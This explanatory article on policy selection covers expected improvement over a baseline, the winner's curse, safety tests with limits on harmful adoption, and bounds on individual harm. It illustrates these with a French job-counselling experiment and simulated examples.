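# Expected improvement as an objective for policy selection: weighing gains over a baseline against the risk of doing worse

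## Policies, baselines and why the best-looking candidate can be worse

Policy selection is the choice, from limited data, between a decision rule already in use and one or more possible replacements. The rule might determine which patients a hospital refers to specialists or who sees an advertisement on a website. Past records or an experiment give a rough estimate of how well a replacement would perform. Expected improvement scores the procedure used to make the choice. It is the average change in true performance that the procedure brings, counting zero whenever the old rule is kept. A procedure that switches readily will capture more of the available improvements, but it will also sometimes replace a good rule with a worse one. Much of the theory concerns how to gain as much improvement as possible while keeping the chance of a change for the worse below an agreed limit.

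### A counselling service that decides by age

In 2007 France ran two intensive counselling programmes for people at risk of long-term unemployment, one staffed by the public employment service and the other run by private contractors. Both lasted six months and gave each adviser 40 clients instead of the usual 120 or so. Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand (2014), in *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers*, reported the experiment that compared them. At the first interview a computer program randomly assigned each of 43,977 job seekers to the public programme, the private programme or the standard service. People could decline an intensive programme, so the results measure the effect of offering it.

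Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, used the same data to pose a hypothetical decision. In it, every job seeker currently gets the private programme, and the service is considering moving everyone at or above a cutoff age to the public one. "Treatment" means the public programme, so "treat no one" means leaving everybody in private counselling.

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns an action to each case, so every cutoff age defines a different policy. The value of a policy, V(π), is the true average outcome if it applied to the whole population; here that is the share of job seekers back in work within six months. The baseline policy π₀ is the one in use, "treat no one", and the other cutoffs are the candidates. The gain of a candidate is the difference

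Δ(π) = V(π) − V(π₀),

which is negative when the candidate is harmful. These quantities are fixed facts about the population, although nobody observes them.

The gain from one policy over another comes only from the people they treat differently. About half of the job seekers in the French experiment were 36 or older, so a cutoff at 36 changes the programme for that half. If the public programme raised re-employment among them by 3 percentage points (an invented figure), the gain over the whole population would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If it also lowered re-employment among younger people by 1 point, moving everybody to the public programme would gain only 1.0 point, so the age rule would be better. Such differences are plausible, since Behaghel and colleagues found the private programme significantly less effective for the most employable job seekers.

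The same terms apply to sequences of decisions. A counsellor who meets a client every week chooses an action each time, and that choice affects the client's situation at the next meeting. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies such problems, usually models them as a Markov decision process. This consists of states (the client's situation at a meeting), actions (what the counsellor can do), rewards (say, 1 in the week the client starts a job and 0 otherwise) and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. A trajectory is one client's full record of states, actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of the rewards, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later ones. With γ = 0.99 per week,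 a job started in week ten counts for 0.91. The value of a policy is its expected return. Baseline and gain mean the same as before, but estimation is harder because a new policy can lead clients into situations that rarely arose under the old one.

### Estimates and the two mistakes

Each job seeker went through one track, and nobody can know how the same person would have fared in another. Random assignment still makes it possible to estimate average effects, because the groups differ only by chance and by the programme offered. After six months, 23.0% of the standard group had left the unemployment register for a job. Behaghel and colleagues estimated that an offer of the public programme raised this share by 3.2 percentage points and an offer of the private programme by 1.8.

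Another random sample of the same size would have produced somewhat different estimates. The standard error measures this variation as the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. It was 1.2 points for the public programme and 0.9 for the private one, mainly because the public arm had only 3,385 people and the private arm had 36,027. The arms were deliberately unequal because each programme had local enrolment targets to meet. As a result, the probability of assignment was as high as 85% for the private programme and as low as 6% for the public one. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times the data.

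A lower confidence bound turns an estimate and its standard error into a cautious figure. When estimates are roughly normally distributed, the bound is

estimated gain − z × standard error,

where z is 1.645 for a bound that lies below the true gain in 95% of repeated samples. The probability attaches to the sampling, since the true gain does not move. A safety test is the rule that a candidate replaces the baseline only if this bound is above zero.

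The result of a safety test depends on which policy is already in place. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus (2022) estimated that switching all job seekers from private to public counselling would yield a gain of 1.22 points, with a 90% interval from −0.35 to 2.8. A 90% interval leaves 5% on each side, so its lower end is also the 95% lower confidence bound. Although the estimate favours the public programme, this bound is below zero, so a service that applied the safety test would keep the private contractors. If the standard service had been the baseline, the public programme would have passed, with a lower bound of 3.2 − 1.645 × 1.2 ≈ 1.2 points.

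The decision to switch also depends on which outcome is measured. The public programme cost about €657 per client, while the contractors received between €900 and €3,947. A service that included costs in its measure of value might well switch policies based on evidence that the test rejected.

The service can make a harmful adoption, which means adopting a policy that is worse than the baseline, or it can mistakenly keep the baseline when the candidate is better. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of the econometric literature, gives the average loss from each mistake for a rule that adopts the candidate whenever its estimated gain exceeds a threshold T. If the true gain Δ is negative, the average loss is −Δ times the probability that the estimate exceeds T. If Δ is positive, the average loss is Δ times the probability that the estimate is at or below T.

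Raising the threshold T makes adopting a harmful candidate less likely but rejecting a good one more likely. With T = 0 and a standard error of 1 point, close to that of the private-to-public comparison, a candidate whose true gain is −1 is adopted 16% of the time, and one whose true gain is +1 is rejected equally often. The 95% safety test, which amounts to T = 1.645, cuts adoption of the harmful candidate to 0.4% but rejects the good one 74% of the time. Four times as much data would reduce the 74% to about 36%, with the same 95% bound.

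### Why the highest estimate misleads

So far there has been only one candidate, but an age rule offers dozens of possible cutoffs. The obvious way to choose among them is to pick the one with the highest estimated gain. Econometricians call this empirical welfare maximisation when the candidates form a class of policies.

Suppose ten candidates all have a true gain of zero, and their estimated gains are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, each with a standard error of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, and the chance that all ten fall below zero is 1 in 1,024. The average highest estimate rises with the number of candidates, from 0.85 with three to 2.51 with a hundred, even though none of them improves on the baseline.

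Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect one of its names; "winner's curse" is the other. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive it from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest of the true means:

E[max(μ̂₁, μ̂₂)] ≥ max(μ₁, μ₂).

A policy can have the highest estimated value because it is good or because the sample happened to suit it, so picking the highest estimate selects for both quality and luck.

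An inflated estimate does no damage by itself. Berman and colleagues distinguish the overstatement from regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best available option. In the example with ten zeros, the winner looks 1.54 better than it is on average, but regret is zero because every option is as good as the baseline. If all ten true gains are instead −0.5, the highest estimate still averages 1.04, and at least one estimate is positive in 97.5% of samples. Anyone who adopts the top candidate whenever its estimate is positive will therefore almost always end up with something worse than the baseline. With only one such candidate, this would happen 31% of the time.

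Cho and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation with 2,000 observations per data set. The treatment lowered everyone's outcome by 0.25, a small effect relative to the ordinary spread of outcomes, so the best policy was to treat no one. Choosing the cutoff with the largest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. The candidates were not independent, since neighbouring cutoffs treat mostly the same people, and that overlap usually weakens the effect, but it was still severe. The procedures with a safety test kept their error rates below the chosen ceiling at every level tried, from 1% to 20%.

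The disappointment from choosing the highest estimate shrinks as the candidates' true values lie further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some faulty simulation figures in their article, and this pattern still held. When one policy is far ahead, noise seldom changes the order. With a mature baseline, the true values tend to be close together. Berman and colleagues describe a "champion-challenger" experiment in which people have already tuned the existing version, so most new variants probably add nothing. This is close to the example with ten zeros, and it is ordinary for an organisation that has been improving its policy for years.

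The problem is worse when some candidates' gains are estimated less precisely than others'. If one candidate has a true gain of 1 and a standard error of 0.5, and another has a true gain of −1 and a standard error of 3, the harmful one has the higher estimate about a quarter of the time. If both standard errors were 0.5, this would happen in about two of every thousand samples. With age cutoffs, the policies that move more people tend to have the less precise estimates. Only people whose programme changes contribute to the estimate, so if outcomes vary equally at all ages, the estimated gain from moving everybody has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as the one from moving half.

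When a computer searches a rich class of policies, errors have more chance to affect which one it chooses. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, observe that an optimiser can exploit mistakes in the model that predicts outcomes, and that predicted gains over the incumbent policy then often fail to appear in later evaluation. Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh data removes the part of the overstatement that comes from chance. But *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that if the model is systematically wrong, the bias persists even when policies are chosen and evaluated on separate samples.

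Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate can still be reasonable. In the simulations by Berman and colleagues, uncorrected estimates kept regret lowest whenever the treatments really differed. Opocher also reviews a 2009 result by Hirano and Porter on choosing between a single innovation and the status quo. In large samples, when the two options are nearly equal in value and both kinds of mistake count equally, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than adopting the innovation whenever its estimated gain is positive. The case for a stricter test therefore requires either that a loss relative to the baseline matter more than a missed gain of the same size, or that there be reason to think most candidates are worse than what they would replace.

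### Where the problem comes from

The idea of judging a decision rule by its consequences over repeated samples goes back to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Leonard Savage around 1950. Manski's *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004) applied it to a planner who assigns treatments using data from a randomised experiment, and measured rules by their worst-case regret. In a later talk, Manski traced his interest in the problem to earlier work on cases where even perfect knowledge of everything observable would not show which treatment is better on average.

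Reinforcement learning researchers approached the question as one of safety. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) let the user set a minimum level of performance and a tolerated probability δ of falling below it. Their algorithm searches for a promising policy on one fifth of the data, tests it on the rest, and either returns that policy or reports that it found no solution. The minimum is a fixed number, but Cho and colleagues (2024) point out that a baseline's value is often an estimate, and they directly test the difference between the candidate and the baseline. They also explicitly define expected improvement as the average gain of whatever policy an algorithm selects, and look for algorithms that increase it while keeping the probability of adopting a harmful policy within a set limit.

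Later work has kept that structure. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learned policy abstain in uncertain cases, leaves those cases to the baseline, and reports the gain in value separately from the rate of harmful adoptions. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies the rule to language models that generate N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. The baseline is a single answer, and the procedure moves to a larger N only when the lower confidence bound on the gain is positive.

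## Writing down the objective and the limit on harm

A selection procedure turns a data set into a choice of policy, written π̂, which may be the baseline itself. Written as one problem, with the error level renamed δ, the aim of Cho and colleagues is to

maximise E[V(π̂) − V(π₀)]

subject to P(V(π̂) < V(π₀)) ≤ δ for every data distribution allowed.

The first line is the expected improvement of the procedure, and the second caps the probability of a harmful adoption.

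### What is random and what is fixed

Only the chosen policy π̂ is random in these formulas. Each cutoff age has a fixed true value, but the service could have chosen a different cutoff if it had drawn a different sample of job seekers. The expectation and the probability are both averages over the samples it could have drawn.

The limit δ therefore describes the procedure. If the service repeated the experiment and the selection many times with δ = 5%, at most 5% of the repetitions would end with a policy worse than the baseline. After a single run, the chosen policy is either worse than the baseline or not, and 5% is not the probability that it is worse. Thomas and colleagues similarly wrote in 2015 that calling a policy safe expresses a belief based on the observed data rather than a property of the policy itself.

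The limit must hold for every allowed distribution because nobody knows which one produced the data. Cho and colleagues allow any distribution that meets three conditions. One person's treatment must not affect another's outcome. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone received the treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. Everyone must also have had a real chance of receiving either option. Their guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the worst error rate across these distributions is at most δ as the sample size goes to infinity. In a small sample it can be somewhat higher.

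A service that never changes anything satisfies the limit in every population but gains nothing. A service could instead adopt the cutoff of 36 without looking at any data. No procedure would beat this in a population where 36 is the best cutoff, but it would certainly do harm in a population where 36 is worse than the baseline, so the limit rules it out.

Expected improvement also varies across populations, and usually no single procedure has the highest value in all of them. The exception is the simplest case, with one candidate and a normally distributed estimate whose standard error is known. There, the Karlin–Rubin theorem, a classical result on hypothesis tests, implies that the safety test is the best rule within the limit on harm for every positive gain. With several candidates, no rule is best in every population, and Cho and colleagues offer heuristics.

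Subtracting V(π₀) does not change the ranking of procedures within one population, because the baseline's value is the same whatever the procedure chooses. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) uses the same argument for regret averaged over a prior distribution. Because the value of the best policy does not depend on the choice, minimising average regret and maximising average value lead to the same policy. The baseline does matter for the limit on harm, since a choice counts as harmful if its value is below V(π₀).

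Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, gave the general form of such problems. Ordinary machine learning searches for the best solution. They search for the best algorithm among those whose output a(D), computed from random data D, satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is a measure of undesirable behaviour that the user picks. Taking g to be the baseline's value minus the new policy's value gives the limit above. They named these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes their appeal in practical terms: the user can directly ask for a probability of harm of at most 5%, with no penalty weights to tune.

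Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested the idea on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Each policy set the insulin dose before meals, and it counted as harmful if it caused low blood sugar more often than the initial policy. Across 200 trials, a standard algorithm often returned harmful policies, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. A penalty in the objective changes how the algorithm ranks policies, but it doesn't limit how often the algorithm misjudges them.

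### Adoption probability times gain

With a finite list of candidates, expected improvement is a sum:

E[V(π̂) − V(π₀)] = Σ P(π̂ = π) × Δ(π).

To calculate the expected improvement, we multiply each candidate's true gain by the probability that the procedure adopts it, then add the results. The baseline contributes zero. The probability of a harmful adoption is the sum of the adoption probabilities for candidates with negative gains.

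Suppose a procedure adopts a cutoff with a gain of 1 percentage point in half of all samples, adopts one with a gain of −0.5 points in a tenth of them, and keeps the baseline in the rest. Its expected improvement is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45 points, and its probability of harm is 10%. If the second cutoff's gain were −0.01 points, the probability of harm would still be 10%, because it depends only on how often the procedure adopts a harmful cutoff. Other definitions of harm also consider the size of the loss.

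For a single candidate the adoption probability has a simple formula. Let the estimate Δ̂ be normal with mean Δ and standard error s, and let the rule adopt the candidate when Δ̂ exceeds z × s. A 5% safety test has z = 1.645, and z = 0 means adopting whenever the estimate is positive. The probability that Δ̂ exceeds zs is Φ(Δ/s − z), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The expected improvement is therefore

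Δ × Φ(Δ/s − z).

With a standard error of 0.5 points, a good candidate and a harmful one give these results:

| True gain Δ | Adopt if the estimate is positive (z = 0) | 5% safety test (z = 1.645) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% × 1 = 0.977 | 63.9% × 1 = 0.639 |
| −0.5 | 15.9% × (−0.5) = −0.079 | 0.4% × (−0.5) = −0.002 |

The test lowers the average gain by 0.339 points if the candidate is good and raises it by 0.077 points if the candidate is harmful. It raises the average gain overall only if harmful candidates of this kind outnumber the good ones by more than 4.4 to 1.

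The saving is small partly because a candidate slightly worse than the baseline has a high chance of adoption but does little damage, while a much worse one rarely produces a positive estimate. With z = 0, a candidate's average loss is at most 0.17 standard errors, which occurs when its true gain is about −0.75 standard errors. The 5% test reduces this maximum to about 0.008 standard errors.

Cho and colleagues also use the product of adoption probability and gain to decide which cutoff to test. They estimate both factors from a small part of the data and pick the cutoff with the largest product.

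### Using a record of past candidates

The ratio of 4.4 to 1 is useful only to someone who knows how common good and harmful candidates are. Companies that run many online experiments have some idea of this. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) fitted normal distributions to the effects measured in three series of experiments at Netflix, and report that such distributions are typically centred near zero with considerable spread. They use the fitted distribution as the prior for a new idea's gain, then apply Bayes' rule to combine it with the new experiment's estimate and obtain a posterior distribution for the gain.

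If only the average gain matters, the best rule is to adopt the candidate whenever the posterior mean of its gain is positive. For any data set, the expected gain is the posterior mean if we adopt the candidate and zero if we keep the baseline, so this rule always picks the larger of the two. It does not limit the probability of harm.

Suppose the prior is normal with mean μ and variance τ². The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean:

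M = (τ²Δ̂ + s²μ) / (τ² + s²).

M is positive when Δ̂ exceeds −μs²/τ². If candidates are no better or worse than the baseline on average (μ = 0), the cutoff is zero. This means adopting any candidate with a one-sided p-value below 0.5, a threshold far above the customary 0.05. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) proves that the cutoff is also zero for a broader family of symmetric priors and errors, provided the average gain is zero.

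When μ is negative, the rule requires stronger evidence. With τ = s = 1, the cutoff of 1.645 used in the 5% test would be optimal only if μ were −1.645, in which case only one candidate in twenty would be better than the baseline. Sudijono and colleagues drew several priors that would justify the usual threshold and judged them too pessimistic for the Netflix data.

The average return from this rule has a closed form. Before the experiment nobody knows what M will be, but under these assumptions it is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation

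ω = τ² / √(τ² + s²).

The expected return is the average of M when it is positive and zero otherwise:

E[max(M, 0)] = μΦ(μ/ω) + ωφ(μ/ω),

where φ is the standard normal density. The first term is the prior mean times the probability of adoption. The second is positive because adoption happens only when the data turn out favourably.

Sudijono and colleagues call this the production function. It gives the expected gain from testing one idea as a function of n, the number of people in the experiment, so it can also help in planning how large experiments should be. The gain depends on n through s² = σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise per person. With μ = 0 and τ = s = 1, ω is 0.707 and the expected gain is 0.707 × 0.399 = 0.282. If μ falls to −0.5, the best cutoff rises to 0.5 and the expected gain drops to 0.100. Adopting every idea with a positive estimate would then yield 0.084, so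 ignoring the prior loses about a sixth of the gain.

### The formula of the same name in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation also has a quantity called expected improvement. The method looks for the highest point of a function that takes substantial time or resources to evaluate, such as the accuracy of a machine learning model as a function of its training settings. It keeps a probability distribution over the function's unknown values and chooses where to evaluate next by scoring each possible point with an acquisition function, such as expected improvement. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, attributes expected improvement to Jonas Močkus in the 1970s and its popularity to a 1998 article by Jones and colleagues.

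Let f* be the best value found so far and Δ = f(x) − f* the unknown gain at a new point x. If the current distribution of Δ is normal with mean m and standard deviation r, the score is

E[max(Δ, 0)] = mΦ(m/r) + rφ(m/r).

*Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives this closed form in the same notation of means and standard deviations. The formula matches the production function term by term because both are the average positive part of a normal variable, though the variable is different in each.

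In Bayesian optimisation, the maximum applies to the true gain, Δ. Frazier's derivation assumes that evaluating a point reveals its value without noise and that the user must finally return a point already evaluated. If the new point is worse, the user keeps the old one, so every negative value of Δ counts as zero. In policy selection, the experiment gives only a noisy estimate. The decision-maker can discard a candidate whose posterior mean is negative, but may still adopt one whose true gain is negative if its data happened to look good. The maximum therefore applies to the posterior mean, M, which varies less than Δ because ω is smaller than τ.

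With μ = 0 and τ = s = 1, the Bayesian-optimisation formula gives 0.399, against 0.282 for the production function. A decision-maker who knew every true gain would achieve the first figure. The gap shrinks as the noise falls and is zero when there is no noise.

Cho and colleagues' expected improvement keeps the true gains fixed and averages over data sets. It can be negative, as it was for the harmful candidate above. The acquisition function keeps the existing data fixed, averages over the unknown gain, and is never negative. The production function averages over both the data and the gain, so it equals the prior average of Cho and colleagues' quantity for the posterior-mean rule.

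Suppose one candidate's gain has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 3, and another's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected improvement scores are 0.763 and 0.542, so Bayesian optimisation would evaluate the first. That is sensible if a bad result wastes only the trial. But someone who adopted the first candidate because of its score would lose 1 on average.

The knowledge gradient, another acquisition function that Frazier describes, is more closely related to the production function. It measures how much one more observation would raise the highest posterior mean on average, so it allows for noise. With one candidate and a baseline whose gain is zero by definition, it equals the production function minus max(μ, 0), so the two are equal when μ is zero or negative. *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) shows that the knowledge gradient reduces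 to expected improvement when measurements have no noise and the final choice must be a point already measured.

Noise also makes f* uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) analyses three common substitutes: the best posterior mean anywhere, the best posterior mean among the points sampled, and the best single observation. The last suffers from the winner's curse.

### What a stricter cutoff costs

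The case with μ = 0 and τ = s = 1 is simple enough to show the whole trade-off. Gains come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and each estimate adds independent N(0,1) noise. The estimate then has variance 2, and the posterior mean is half the estimate. A rule that adopts the candidate when the estimate exceeds c has an expected gain of

E[½Δ̂ when Δ̂ > c, and 0 otherwise] = φ(c/√2) / √2.

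Cutoffs of 0, 0.842 and 1.645 give expected improvements of 0.282, 0.236 and 0.143, respectively. Safety tests with δ = 20% and δ = 5% use the cutoffs 0.842 and 1.645.

For c = 0, the probability of a harmful adoption can be found geometrically. If each case is plotted as a point, with the true gain on one axis and the noise on the other, every direction from the origin is equally likely, because the two are independent and have the same spread. A harmful adoption requires a negative gain and noise large enough to make the sum positive. The points that satisfy both conditions fill a 45-degree wedge, one eighth of the circle, so the probability is 12.5%. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) derives a general formula for marketing experiments that compare two treatments and then give everyone else the apparent winner. When the true difference and the noise have equal variances, the formula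 also gives one eighth for each direction of error.

For other cutoffs, the probability is the integral of φ(t)Φ(t − c) over all negative gains t, which can be evaluated numerically. The percentages in the table are shares of all candidates tested, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Rule | Cutoff | Adopted | Harmful adoptions | Gain from good adoptions | Loss from harmful ones | Expected gain |
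|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt if the estimate is positive | 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.341 | 0.058 | 0.282 |
| 20% safety test | 0.842 | 27.6% | 3.8% | 0.251 | 0.015 | 0.236 |
| 5% safety test | 1.645 | 12.2% | 0.75% | 0.146 | 0.002 | 0.143 |
| Perfect knowledge of gains | none | 50% | 0% | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 |

The 20% test removes about 70% of the harmful adoptions and gives up 16% of the expected gain. Tightening it to 5% removes most of the remaining harm but gives up another third of the original gain. The decision-maker forgoes about 2 units of gains for each unit of loss avoided by the 20% test, and nearly 9 for each further unit avoided by tightening it to 5%.

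It rises so steeply because the remaining errors are mostly small. The average harmful adoption at a cutoff of zero loses 0.47, while the average harmful candidate would lose 0.80 if adopted. Feit and Berman likewise observe that mistakes in their marketing tests are most likely when the two treatments are nearly equal, and that those mistakes cost little profit.

The price also depends on how noisy the data are. When μ = 0, a test with cutoff z × s keeps the following share of the gain available at a cutoff of zero:

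exp(−z²s² / (2(τ² + s²))).

For the 5% test with τ = s = 1, the share is 51%. Four times as much data would reduce s² to 0.25 and raise the share to 76%. As the noise becomes much larger than the differences between candidates, the share falls towards 26%.

Sudijono and colleagues found even larger losses in simulations based on Netflix's experiments, where using the customary significance threshold could lose nearly 80% of the attainable return. Their cutoff was 1.96 standard errors, stricter than the 1.645 of a one-sided 5% test. With a cutoff of 1.96, the formula gives an 80% loss when the noise variance is five times the variance of the true gains.

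### Why the 5% test does harm in only 0.75% of cases

The 5% limit applies to the worst case, a candidate just below the baseline, which passes the test almost exactly 5% of the time. A candidate with a gain of −0.5 passes 1.6% of the time, and one with a gain of −2 passes about once in 7,500 attempts. Averaged over all harmful candidates in the N(0,1) example, the chance of passing is 1.5%. Half of all candidates are harmful, so the chance that a randomly drawn candidate is harmful and passes is 0.75%.

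The test is correctly calibrated, since its error rate reaches 5% at the edge of harm, as intended. About 6% of the policies it adopts are worse than the baseline, not 0.75%, because 0.75% is a share of all candidates and the procedure adopts only 12.2% of them.

Someone who trusted the prior could apply the 5% limit to the average candidate instead of the worst one. A cutoff of 0.676 would then lead to harmful adoptions in 5% of cases and an expected gain of 0.252, compared with 0.143 for the worst-case 5% test. But this cutoff is a 25% test by the worst-case standard, so if the prior were wrong and every candidate were slightly worse than the baseline, it would lead to a harmful adoption about a quarter of the time.

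## Deciding which harm to limit

So far a policy has counted as harmful whenever its average value is below the baseline's. A service could instead require a new policy to meet a fixed target, or accept a small loss. It might also care about the size of a loss, the people who end up worse off, or a second outcome such as wages. These choices set different limits, and a procedure can meet one limit while breaking another.

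### A fixed floor, the baseline or a margin below it

Suppose a new policy returns 24.5% of job seekers to work. Whether it counts as harmful depends on the limit, and sometimes on the baseline's true value:

| Limit | Baseline at 25% | Baseline at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative to the baseline: P(V(π̂) < V(π₀)) ≤ δ | Harmful | Harmful |
| Fixed floor v = 24%: P(V(π̂) < v) ≤ δ | Not harmful | Not harmful |
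| Margin ζ = 1 point: P(V(π̂) < V(π₀) − ζ) ≤ δ | Not harmful | Harmful |

A fixed floor suits an external requirement, such as a contract that pays only if at least 24% of clients find work. It is a poor substitute for the baseline, because the baseline's value is usually an estimate.

Suppose a service estimates the baseline's value from past records, with a standard error of 1 point, and uses that estimate as its floor. It then tests a candidate on separate data, also with a standard error of 1 point, and adopts it if the candidate's estimate beats the floor by 1.645 points. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.41 points, so a candidate just below the baseline passes 12% of the time instead of 5%. If the records understate the baseline by 1 point, the chance of passing rises to 26%, and every later candidate tested against the same floor gets the same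 advantage.

The floor can also be too strict. Two neighbouring age cutoffs treat most people alike, so their estimates are positively correlated if they come from the same data. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard error of only 0.45 points. A lead of 0.74 points would then pass a 5% test, but the fixed floor is still 1.645 points.

In *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021) define harm as performing worse than the baseline by more than a margin ζ. Their δ is the Bayesian probability of harm given the observed data, where the uncertainty is about which environment produced the data.

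With a margin ζ, the lower confidence bound on the gain only has to exceed −ζ. If the standard error is 0.5 points and ζ is 0.25, a candidate with a true gain of 1 point passes 80% of the time, up from 64% without a margin. But a candidate just below the baseline passes 13% of the time, because the 5% limit on the chance of passing now applies at a gain of −0.25. Small losses can also add up. Ten replacements, each 0.25 points worse than the last, would lower re-employment by 2.5 points without any of them counting as harmful.

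Margins derived from a proof can be far larger than any a user would choose. One guarantee by Satija and colleagues has a margin of εv/(1 − γ), where v is the highest value in the problem, γ is the discount factor and ε limits how far the new policy may depart from the baseline where data are scarce. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the margin equals v, so the guarantee rules out very little.

### The size of the loss

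A limit on the probability of harm treats a tiny loss and a disaster alike. Let L be the loss relative to the baseline, or zero if there is no loss. Suppose that in 5% of samples procedure A adopts a policy that loses 0.1 points, while in 1% of samples procedure B adopts one that loses 10 points. Both keep the baseline in all other samples.

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, P(L > 0) | 5% | 1% |
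| Expected loss, E[L] | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Conditional value at risk: average L in the worst 5% of samples | 0.1 | 2 |
| Mean square loss, E[L²] | 0.0005 | 1 |

Only the probability of harm favours B. Conditional value at risk averages only the worst cases, so it depends on what share of cases the user includes. B's average loss is 10 over the worst 1% of samples, but 2 over the worst 5%, because the other 4% have no loss.

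A cap on expected loss also allows a lower threshold, measured in standard errors, as data accumulate. Suppose a service with one candidate wants an expected loss of at most 0.05 points, whatever the candidate's true gain. If the standard error is 1 point, the service can adopt the candidate only when the estimate exceeds about 0.79 standard errors, which is equivalent to a safety test at the 21% or 22% level. Once the standard error falls to 0.29 points, it can adopt on any positive estimate, because the expected loss from mistaken adoption stays within the cap. A 5% limit on the probability of harm would still require an estimate above 1.645 standard errors.

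Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2024), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, penalise large errors more than proportionally. They replace average regret with the average of a nonlinear function of regret, g(r). When g(r) = r², this average is the mean square regret, which equals the squared average regret plus the variance of regret. They also let the planner treat only a share of the population.

Squaring regret favors such a split. If a planner cannot tell which option is better and giving everyone the wrong one produces a regret of 1, tossing a coin for the whole population gives an average squared regret of 0.5. Treating half the people guarantees a regret of 0.5, which squares to 0.25.

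Kitagawa and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has produced 100 successes and 99 failures, scored +1 and −1, against a status quo of zero. A planner who adopts the treatment whenever its average score is positive would treat everyone, but would treat no one if one of the successes had been a failure. The rule that minimises worst-case mean square regret would treat 54% of people in the first case and 46% in the second.

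In the second example, the true gain is 1, and the planner sees one observation of it with a standard deviation of 1. If the planner adopts the policy whenever the observation is positive, regret reaches its maximum of 1 in 16% of samples. With the fractional rule, regret exceeds 0.95 in only 1.4% of samples, but average regret rises from 0.159 to 0.209.

The regret in that example is a missed gain, since the treatment is better than the status quo. Someone who wants to limit only harm would have to apply g only to losses below the baseline. But the fractional rule is symmetric, so for a treatment with a true gain of −1 it would produce a loss above 0.95 in the same 1.4% of samples. It also never sets the treated share to exactly zero, so its probability of harm for this treatment, as defined in the previous section, would be 100%, although the loss is usually small.

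### People made worse off by a better policy

A policy can raise the average while leaving some people worse off. Let Y(0) be 1 if a job seeker would find work under the baseline and 0 otherwise, and let Y(1) be the same for the new policy. The individual harm rate, which Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the fraction negatively affected, is

H = P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0).

The average gain is the share of people the change helps minus H, the share it harms. If all four combinations of Y(0) and Y(1) are equally common, the average gain is zero but the change harms a quarter of the population.

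An experiment shows each person under only one policy, so it reveals how many people succeed under each but not how the two groups overlap. If μ₀ and μ₁ are the success rates under the baseline and the new policy, all that follows is

max(μ₀ − μ₁, 0) ≤ H ≤ min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁).

The upper bound holds because everyone harmed succeeds under the baseline and fails under the new policy, so the number harmed cannot exceed the number who succeed under the baseline or the number who fail under the new policy. The lower bound holds because only people harmed by the change reduce the number of successes, so the number harmed must be at least as large as any net fall in successes.

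In the French experiment, the estimates imply re-employment rates of about 24.8% under private counselling and 26.2% under public counselling. If everyone moved to the public programme, anywhere from none to all of the 24.8% who would have found work under private counselling could therefore fail to find it. A larger experiment would not narrow this range, because the range does not come from sampling error.

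Personal characteristics can tighten the bounds, which can be calculated within each group and then averaged. Suppose half the job seekers are young and their rate falls from 30% to 26%, while the rate among the older half rises from 20% to 27%. The average rises by 1.5 points, but the change must harm at least 4% of the young, which is 2% of everybody. The upper bound stays at 25%. It shrinks only if μ₀ + μ₁ exceeds 1 in some group, which is unlikely when most people stay unemployed under either programme.

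Kallus found much the same in the French data. Accounting for job seekers' characteristics narrowed the bounds on harm only a little, but it raised the lower bound for the move from private to public counselling above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would lose out. Moving only groups whose average outcome improves brings the lower bound back to zero, but in the invented example, moving only the older half could still harm up to 10% of all job seekers.

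Tail measures also apply to individuals, where the worst cases are people rather than samples. Kallus shows that for a yes-or-no outcome, the average gain and H determine the average effect on the worst-affected share of people, for any size of share. When the four combinations are equally common, everyone in the worst-affected quarter loses a success, and the worst-affected half lose 0.5 successes on average.

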